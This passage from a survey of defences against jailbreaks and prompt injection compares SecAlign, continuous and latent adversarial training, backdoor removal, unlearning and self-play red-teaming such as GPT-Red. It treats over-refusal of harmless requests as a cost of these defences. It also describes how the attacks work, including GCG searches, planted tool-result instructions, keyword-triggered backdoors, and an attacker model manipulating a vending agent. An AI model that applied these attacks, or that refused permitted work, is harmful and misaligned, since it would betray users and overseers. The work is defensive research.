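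Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta SecAlign*, extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and released the result. Chat models normally have separate roles for the developer, the user and the model itself. Meta SecAlign adds an "input" role for untrusted text, such as a web page or the output of a tool, so an application only has to put such text in that role. In the training examples, the researchers placed the planted instruction before the data half of the time and after it the other half, so that the model would not learn to ignore only the end of a text. They also had the undefended model write both the wanted and the unwanted answers, which kept the training from altering its usual style. Training on the 19,157 examples took seven hours on eight H200 chips.

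They reported these attack success rates on four sets of attacks fixed in advance:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (208 tasks) | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| SEP (9,100 tasks) | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| TaskTracker (31,000 tasks) | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| CyberSecEval2 (55 tasks) | 52.7% | 1.8% |

Accuracy on tests of general knowledge fell by at most two percentage points. These are strong results for attacks that were not in the training data, but none of the attackers could adapt to the defence. *SecOPD* (2026) found that an adaptive attack succeeded 94.0% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter model trained with Meta SecAlign.

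A revised version of the Meta SecAlign paper shows why researchers need to measure usefulness alongside security. On AgentDojo, a test for agents that use tools, the original SecAlign method reduced attack success on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model from 14.7% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the model completed without an attack from 59.8% to 6.2%. With Meta SecAlign, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time and the model completed 84.5% of its tasks. The improvement in task completion over the undefended model was specific to Llama 3.3, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call or had repeated calls in a loop.

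The researchers also tested whether the model could still process text that looks like an instruction by asking it to reword commands without carrying them out. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. The defence requires the application to identify untrusted text. It doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because it assumes the user is honest.

### The cost of searching over words

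StruQ and the two versions of SecAlign train on attacks that a program builds beforehand by joining pieces of text. The attacks stay the same as the model changes, and none of the methods searches for a worst case. The SecAlign paper puts the time for one GCG attack at over 30 minutes, and concludes that such searches could not run during training within a reasonable budget of hundreds of GPU-hours.

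Mazeika and colleagues report that generating a single GCG case against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. R2D2 used 4,000 attack prompts in its updates (500 iterations with eight prompts each), so a new search for each would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2's entire training took only 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs) because its searches were much shorter. With the periodic resets, a prompt in the pool received about 40 search steps on average before it was discarded or training ended, compared with 500 in a standard GCG attack.

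Replacing the gradient search with a language model also makes it practical to generate fresh attacks during training. *SecPO* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, uses an attacker model to propose several planted instructions for each example and a judge model to score how well each one works on the current version of the defended model. It then trains the defended model on the most effective ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips, or 288 GPU-hours, while Meta SecAlign needed at most 8 GPU-hours for a model of the same size. The developers released the attacks so that others can train on them without repeating the search, though this fixed set reflects the weaknesses of the model it was generated against.

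## Perturbing embeddings and hidden activations during training

Embeddings are lists of numbers, so a program can nudge them in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, without searching for words that have the same effect. Continuous adversarial training trains a model on these nudged embeddings instead of on attack prompts. Latent adversarial training nudges the model's hidden activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Both methods need far less computation than a search over words, but users can only send real text, so researchers had to test whether the resulting robustness also holds against text attacks.

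### Why nudging numbers is cheaper than choosing words

One forward and one backward pass through a model give the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in a prompt's embeddings, so an attack can adjust all of them at once. The gradient is unreliable for choosing tokens, because swapping a token replaces its whole embedding, and that change is often too large for the gradient to predict its effect. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on hundreds of them at every step and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

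In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues compared how many forward and backward passes through the model each method needs. For one prompt, R2D2's five search steps take 2,570 passes, while ten steps on embeddings take 20. Over whole training runs, they counted 165.6 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for their own method, a 708-fold difference. The R2D2 total assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attack prompts each, based on R2D2's published code, but the R2D2 paper describes 500 updates with eight prompts each, which would reduce the difference to roughly 45-fold.

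The perturbed embeddings usually match no token, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points in embedding space and the search ends between them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, note that some patterns of hidden activations likewise cannot arise from any real input. They regard this as an advantage, because a search that is not limited to real inputs can make a model fail without first finding a prompt that causes the failure.

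As with FreeLB, however, the limit on the size of each nudge can put real attacks out of reach.

### Continuous adversarial training

The method of Xhonneux and colleagues, which they call CAT, starts with a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The program looks for a perturbation δ that makes the harmful reply more likely, repeating this step ten times:

δ ← δ + α × sign(gradient of log p(ŷ | x + δ)).

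Here x + δ stands for the request's embeddings with the perturbation added, and α is the step size. The part of δ added to each token can be no longer than ε. For the models with 7 billion parameters, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of an embedding. The program then updates the model's weights to lower

−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u).

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third term, the retain loss, keeps the model useful, as in R2D2. It uses a normal request x_u and a good answer y_u. Each training run used seven ordinary UltraChat conversations for every harmful request.

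The second term, log p, differs from R2D2's "away" loss, −log(1 − p), which levels off once the harmful reply is unlikely. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% lowers R2D2's loss by less than 0.01 but lowers log p by 2.3. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. With their own version, the model stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed the term too far, so they set a threshold beyond which further reductions barely change the loss.

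They tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 requests from HarmBench. These are the results for three of them, with the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered:

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B with CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
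| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly made the models more robust to GCG's token strings, although they had seen none in training. It made them much less robust to PAIR, whose prompts are fluent prose, than to GCG. The test used only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

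A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It is related to the preference training used in SecAlign. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the refusal against the harmful reply, comparing the new model under attack with the original model without one. CAPO minimises

(h − 1/(2β))².

When β is 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the loss is lowest when training has multiplied those odds by e², or about 7.4, and it rises if they increase further. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced the success rates of GCG and PAIR to zero, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

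Fine-tuning Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the CAPO loss but no perturbation lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points on one model and raised it by 2.5 points on the other, so the gains depended on the perturbations. Searching for perturbations in one step instead of ten during training still lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points. One-step training of image models had failed against stronger attacks, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested their one-step version only against GCG.

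Attacks on the trained models' embeddings with no limit on the size of the perturbation still made every model produce harmful replies. CAT had made these replies harder to elicit with small perturbations, but it had not removed the models' ability to produce them.

### Perturbing the layers inside

In latent adversarial training, the program runs the first layers f of the model normally, adds a perturbation to their output, and passes the result to the remaining layers g. Casper and colleagues write the objective as

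min_θ Σ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

They moved the perturbation deeper because hidden layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do, so a small change there may correspond to a change in meaning that would otherwise require altering many words. They perturbed one fairly early layer, such as the fourth of 32 in Llama 2 7B. They limited the size of δ and also clipped each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant regions.

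Latent training brought only small gains on text. On the injury classifier data that Ziegler and colleagues collected, it improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to human-written attacks by about 1% more than embedding perturbations did. The results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. Nobody has a principled way to choose ε, because the size of a change to hidden activations has no obvious meaning.

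This search was only for perturbations that raised the loss on the correct output. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead searched for perturbations that would produce a particular harmful reply, as CAT does. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, which were 8, 16, 24 and 30 for jailbreaks. They limited the length of the perturbation separately at each layer, choosing the limits by trying several values, and perturbed only the prompt positions.

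They applied this together with embedding perturbations to Llama 3 8B, and compared it with refusal training on the same kind of data without perturbations:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

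Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement, except against PAIR, which succeeded more often after it. Adding the perturbations cut the attacks' remaining success rates by at least half. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In a test on Llama 2, R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU-hours as this method. The researchers could still jailbreak the new Llama 3 model by hand.

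### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone can plant one by tampering with training data. Backdoors are hard to remove with adversarial training because the trigger may be any word or phrase, and the model cannot learn to ignore a trigger that the search for adversarial inputs never finds.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training often failed to remove this backdoor and could even strengthen it.

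If a backdoor trigger works by pushing the model's activations into a certain state, a latent attacker might be able to find that state by searching over activations, without knowing the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models from a backdoor-finding competition, each of which gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret keyword. They assumed that the defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like but not the keyword. A separate model rated each reply for safety, and the retrained models' replies to prompts without the keyword scored about 3 to 4.

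With the keyword, four of the original models scored between −12.9 and −4.6. Ordinary preference training raised these scores only to between −8.7 and −1.3. Adding latent perturbations raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8, with little effect on replies to normal prompts. On the fifth model, ordinary preference training entrenched the backdoor, while training with latent perturbations removed it when the researchers also supplied a competition team's guesses at the keyword.

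Sheshadri and colleagues call latent training a solution to the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on that paper's models. The backdoors they tested had keyword triggers, and the defender had examples of the kind of harm to look for. Casper and colleagues had earlier got mixed results when they searched for perturbations without a target behaviour. They planted eight backdoors in Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on clean text. Latent perturbations removed the backdoors better than embedding perturbations with one dataset and worse with another. In some runs, latent, embedding and random perturbations all strengthened the backdoors. Knowing what behaviour to look for may therefore matter as much as whether the perturbations are applied to embeddings or hidden activations.

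### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. Fine-tuning often only hides the knowledge, and an attacker with the weights can recover it by training the model a little more. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the model's hidden activations to make the unwanted text more likely, and trained the model to suppress that text despite the perturbations.

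The researchers used Zephyr 7B, which correctly answered 62.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A basic unlearning method reduced the score to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations reduced it to 26.9%. The researchers then trained each model repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten text, for up to 20 steps. The score rose to 63.0% with the basic method and to 55.4% with latent training. Across all their methods, in both biology and cybersecurity, this brief retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without latent perturbations and 59.9% with them. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was evidently still in the model.

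### Circuit breakers and MixAT

Circuit breakers also change a model's hidden activations, but without searching for an attack. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as fine-tuning that makes the model's internal representation of harmful content perpendicular to the original model's. Later layers then no longer receive the pattern they would normally use to produce a harmful reply.

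Assogba and colleagues compared defences on four models and found that circuit breakers generally had the worst balance of safety and usefulness, because the fluency of replies fell almost to zero on three of the four models. But they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, where a developer might not mind garbled text. Latent adversarial training had the highest safety scores on three of the four models. Neither result shows how well circuit breakers withstand adaptive attacks, which Nasr and colleagues tested separately.

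MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains on both written jailbreaks and perturbed embeddings. It addresses a gap in CAT, whose small perturbations to a plain harmful request cannot reach a complete rewrite of that request. A set of written jailbreaks can include such rewrites, but it covers few of the possible wordings.

### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) asked why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against altered tokens. They analysed a much simpler system than a chat model. Its "prompt" is a list of N worked examples, each a vector with a numerical answer, followed by a new vector whose answer the system must predict. The answers are an exact linear function of the vectors, but the function changes from prompt to prompt,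 so the system must infer it from the examples.

The system is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, preceded by an embedding matrix W that multiplies every vector. Training perturbs each embedded example by up to ε. In the test, an attacker alters the last M examples before they are embedded, by up to ρ each, which stands in for adding a string of tokens to a request. Fu and Wang proved that the expected error under attack is at most of order

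(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ_1⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant.

The σ values are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Training with a larger ε lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the raw input. For example, if σ_min is 1 and W stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 2 makes the first term 17 times smaller. The proof also requires the vectors to follow a normal distribution, the weights to start in a particular form, and the embeddings to have no more dimensions than the raw vectors. It replaces the true training loss with an upper bound that can be solved exactly.

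This account is plausible, but a falling upper bound doesn't prove that the error falls. The trained system's formula also shows that its predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. A system that always outputs zero is immune to attack because its output doesn't depend on its examples, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The attacker in the theory also makes small numerical changes, whereas a jailbreaker replaces whole words and sentences.

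The bound suggests that W should have no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT and tested it on six models. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred each model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model, with an adjustment for length:

| Model | Original | CAT | CAT with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
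| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The penalty preserved much more of Vicuna's and Mistral's usefulness but made them slightly less resistant to most attacks. On Llama 2 it reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of usefulness, but on Llama 3.1 it made the replies considerably worse. These results only weakly support the theory. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in their own version, and the lower weight alone could explain better replies. Changing the strength of the penalty also had little effect, which they attribute to the optimiser.

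### More varied and cheaper perturbations

A search that always aims for the same harmful reply may expose a model to only one way of failing. This could help explain why Hu and colleagues found that continuous and latent training failed against prompts generated by a diffusion model. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the target reply from the search. The method adds each of a set of learned directions to the activations of an early layer and measures the average shift it causes in a later layer across many harmful requests. It adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of these shifts, the sum of the singular values of the matrix that contains them.

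The nuclear norm rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. After the search, different directions led the model to comply in different ways, such as playing a role, writing code or switching language. The program then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these directions.

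Chen and colleagues compared this with targeted latent training on three models. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The attack figures are average harmfulness scores from an automatic judge, so lower is better.

| Test | Original model | Targeted | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 29.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| TAP | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Requests disguised as coding tasks | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
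| Harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |

The largest gain was against the coding disguise, which targeted training had barely affected. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B, the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as all 512 did, so the variety of directions seems to matter more than their number.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation latent training requires. They report that eight steps of search take about two thirds of it. They ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from its feed-forward blocks, then applied the perturbations to the full model. They also froze the model and trained only a small low-rank correction to its activations, which changes them in only a few directions.

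Correcting only the last token did not work because the attention layers carry over perturbations from earlier tokens, so He and colleagues corrected a stretch of tokens at the end of the text. With the two changes together, each training step took 29.6% less computation and only 0.0118% of the parameters were trained, with a moderate loss of robustness. They studied only classifiers, so the method may work differently on chat models.

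### The price in refused requests

R2D2 scored reasonably well on MT-Bench, but it had a serious fault that the score didn't show. It had partly learned to refuse requests because they were written as plain commands. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in this style, which HarmBench uses for harmful ones, and checked the replies by hand. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely for the same thing. It also answered a politely worded harmful request that it had refused as a command.

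Standard knowledge tests can miss this problem because refusal training affects a model mainly in chat mode, and researchers usually run the tests without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr 7B refused none of them before continuous training with CAT and 217 after it. Phi-3-mini refused only 20 but, as shown above, declined about a third of the harmless commands.

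A method can also look good or bad depending on which harmless requests are used to test it. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of them. When Chen and colleagues applied targeted latent training to the same base model, it refused 38.4% of requests from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The two training runs differed in their details, but the large gap suggests that a model can handle clearly innocent requests well and still refuse many borderline ones.

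The retain loss is the main way to limit such damage. Giving it more weight keeps the model closer to its original behaviour and reduces the effect of the adversarial terms, while a larger ε does the opposite. By varying ε and β on Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues produced models ranging from highly robust but useless to less robust but slightly more capable than the original.

The choice of target for the retain loss also matters. Training on UltraChat's answers can make a strong model imitate weaker ones. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results by penalising differences between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original model's.

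Neither version stops the model from learning to refuse harmless requests unlike those in the retain data. Ordinary conversations rarely include questions about killing a computer process, so a model can refuse them and still keep its retain loss low. Chen and colleagues added 1,000 borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench, none of them in the test set, and trained the model to answer them as before. This probably helped to halve the refusal rate on Llama 3, so their comparison may partly reflect better training data rather than a better search. The original Mistral 7B refused 1.2% of the test prompts, compared with 4.2% after target-free training and 4.7% after targeted training.

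## Training against an attacker that learns

GCG and the searches over embeddings use the same search procedure throughout training, so nothing they find on one example helps them attack the next. In self-play, developers train a language model to search for attacks while they train another model, or the same model in a second role, to defend. The attacks are ordinary text that a real attacker could send, and they change as the defender improves.

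### The game and the training loop

The objective is still a worst case inside an average:

min_D max_A E_task [ success of A's attack on D ].

In adversarial training on images, the inner search finds the worst change to each picture separately. When the attacker is a model that learns, the inner search is over the weights of that one model, which has to learn to write good attacks for any task. Once it has learned, it can write a new attack with little computation, but attacks it never writes have no effect on the defender's training.

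A gradient cannot pass through a choice of words, so both models learn by reinforcement learning. A program gives each output a score, called a reward, and updates the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the loop that OpenAI uses for prompt injection:

1. The program picks a task for the defender, such as a web search, and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as leaking a file.
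2. It picks the one place where the attacker may write, such as the text of a single search result.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final version.
4. The program checks that this version keeps to the limits. If not, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted the attack and finished the user's task.
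7. The program updates both models.

The defender has to finish the task to earn its reward because otherwise it could win every round by doing nothing. For example, an agent that ignores all search results is immune to instructions planted in them but useless. For the same reason, the defender in jailbreak training also earns rewards for answering harmless requests.

### One model in both roles

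In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. They call the method Self-RedTeam and first released it in 2025. As attacker, the model rewrites a given request, disguising it if it is harmful and making it look suspicious if it is harmless. It then replies as defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

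A judge model decides whether the rewritten request was harmful and whether the reply was harmful or a refusal, judging each separately. The defender gains points for giving a harmless reply, refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses points for the opposite. The attacker's score for each of these outcomes is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker also gains points when the defender refuses a harmless request.

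Liu and colleagues proved that, at any Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of this game, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the idealised game, the reward r is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. The attacker tries to minimise the average reward and the defender tries to maximise it.

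To prove this, suppose that some prompt gets an unsafe reply at equilibrium. An attacker who sent only that prompt would hold the defender's average reward to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it could do better by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The guarantee counts a response as safe if the judge rates it safe, even when the judge is wrong. The attacker must be able to send any prompt, but a trained attacker writes only a small fraction of possible prompts. Training must also reach an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues state the theorem does not guarantee.

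The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but chat models sample their replies. For a defender that samples, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If safe replies can earn 1, a model could meet that condition while giving unsafe replies half the time.

The theorem also does not guarantee a useful model. Suppose that a refusal always receives a reward of exactly 0, and that for some request no reply receives a higher reward. Then an attacker who always sends that request and a defender who refuses everything are in equilibrium. The actual training includes harmless requests to prevent this outcome.

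The experiments give better reasons to train both sides together. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. When they trained both through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. An attacker can keep earning rewards with the first trick that works if the defender is fixed, but a defender that learns soon makes that trick fail.

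They also compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, with ordinary conversations added to both kinds of training:

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN attacks that succeeded | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
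| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play helped most on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. It had no advantage on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people had posted online. The gains were uneven against attackers that adapt to the model's replies. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

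Models answered far more harmless requests after self-play than after the targeted latent training of Sheshadri and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues applied the latent method to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. After self-play, it was about 95%. Self-play took less than 50% longer than training on fixed attacks.

### Separate models trained in turn

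Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used separate models for attacker and defender and updated them in alternation, ten steps at a time. Their method, AdvGRPO, relies on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

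If four attempts receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful attempt scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. The update makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four receive the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A defender learns little from a weak attacker, because if every attack fails, the defender gets the same reward each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated when both models started untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Skipping that stage raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the final defender from 21.8% to 32.1%, though the results varied widely between the three runs.

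They compared their defenders with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, a 2025 method by Paulus and colleagues that trains two models with preference optimisation. All the defenders started from Qwen2.5 7B. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
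| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender. AdvGame resisted attacks best but refused more harmless requests. The Self-RedTeam row is less certain because Bullwinkel and colleagues took its figures from the AdvGame paper. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam, with the same starting model, scores 22.2% on DAN and 96.0% on XSTest, which would put it about level with AdvGRPO on both.

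AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though the defender was learning too, so training both sides is evidently not enough to keep attacks varied. Two techniques for varying the attacker's wording did not solve the problem, since an attacker can phrase one strategy in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this narrowness may explain the defender's weakness on DAN. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies or training it against many defenders.

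### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model it announced in July 2026, against many defenders. Attackers that Wallace and colleagues had previously trained against one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. No single attack works on every defender in a varied group, so the attacker has to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others.

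GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent GPT-5 models, making it the largest safety training run any developer has described. Wallace and colleagues adapted the tasks from ones OpenAI already used to train its models, including browsing, email, calls to outside software and coding.

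The attacker may change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. It usually sees the user's latest message and can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also sees the defender's full record of actions and its token probabilities, which few outside attackers would have. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack after each of the defender's responses worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

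A smaller experiment gives the cleanest evidence that the attacker's learning helps. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model trained by self-play. They tested the defender's resistance to direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. On held-out tests, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

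GPT-Red is also a strong attacker outside its training tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested it on a copy of a public prompt-injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. In a separate trial, it also manipulated a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

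### The results for GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on, so GPT-5.6 was not an opponent in GPT-Red's training. Earlier models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

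Wallace and colleagues report these results:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, task sets and one whole domain (coding) kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Copy of the public competition | GPT-Red, searching for new attacks | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks saved from the competition | People, in 2025 | Resisted 100% |
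| One hard class of direct injection | A related attacker model | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not become more robust merely by refusing legitimate requests. GPT-5.6 is much more robust than GPT-5.1, particularly on the hard class. But the two models are several releases apart and differ in many ways besides this training, so the rise from 5.2% to 95.9% does not measure the effect of GPT-Red alone.

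Most of the attacks also came from the same family of attackers as the training data. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This test is harder than one on a random sample, and it shows that the model did more than memorise particular texts. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles attackers with a different style, because GPT-Red wrote both halves.

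The human attacks come from a different source, but people wrote them against earlier models and could not revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's replies. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the model resists adaptive attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate of under 4% as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. An attacker that broke every scenario on its 27th query would therefore score only 3.7%, so the rate is not comparable with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. However, the test left out the additional safeguards that OpenAI runs around its products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

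### Other tests of GPT-5.6 and its successor

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published less favourable results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark called IPI, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, whereas OpenAI's own exercise had shown clear gains with each release. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so the comparison does not rule out a benefit from self-play as a whole, but it suggests that the latest gains against GPT-Red carried over poorly to these attacks.

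The two tests even rank the three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. The GPT-Red figures are those given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*:

| Version | GPT-Red: share of attempts that succeeded | IPI: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three versions, is the most robust against GPT-Red's attacks but by far the least robust on IPI. Part of the difference could come from counting single attempts in one column and groups of 15 in the other, but single IPI attempts against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to the rate for GPT-Red's attacks on it.

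The ranking of Anthropic's own models also depends on the test. On IPI, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. But in another prompt-injection test, which Anthropic ran without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. No single injection benchmark is therefore a reliable measure of robustness.

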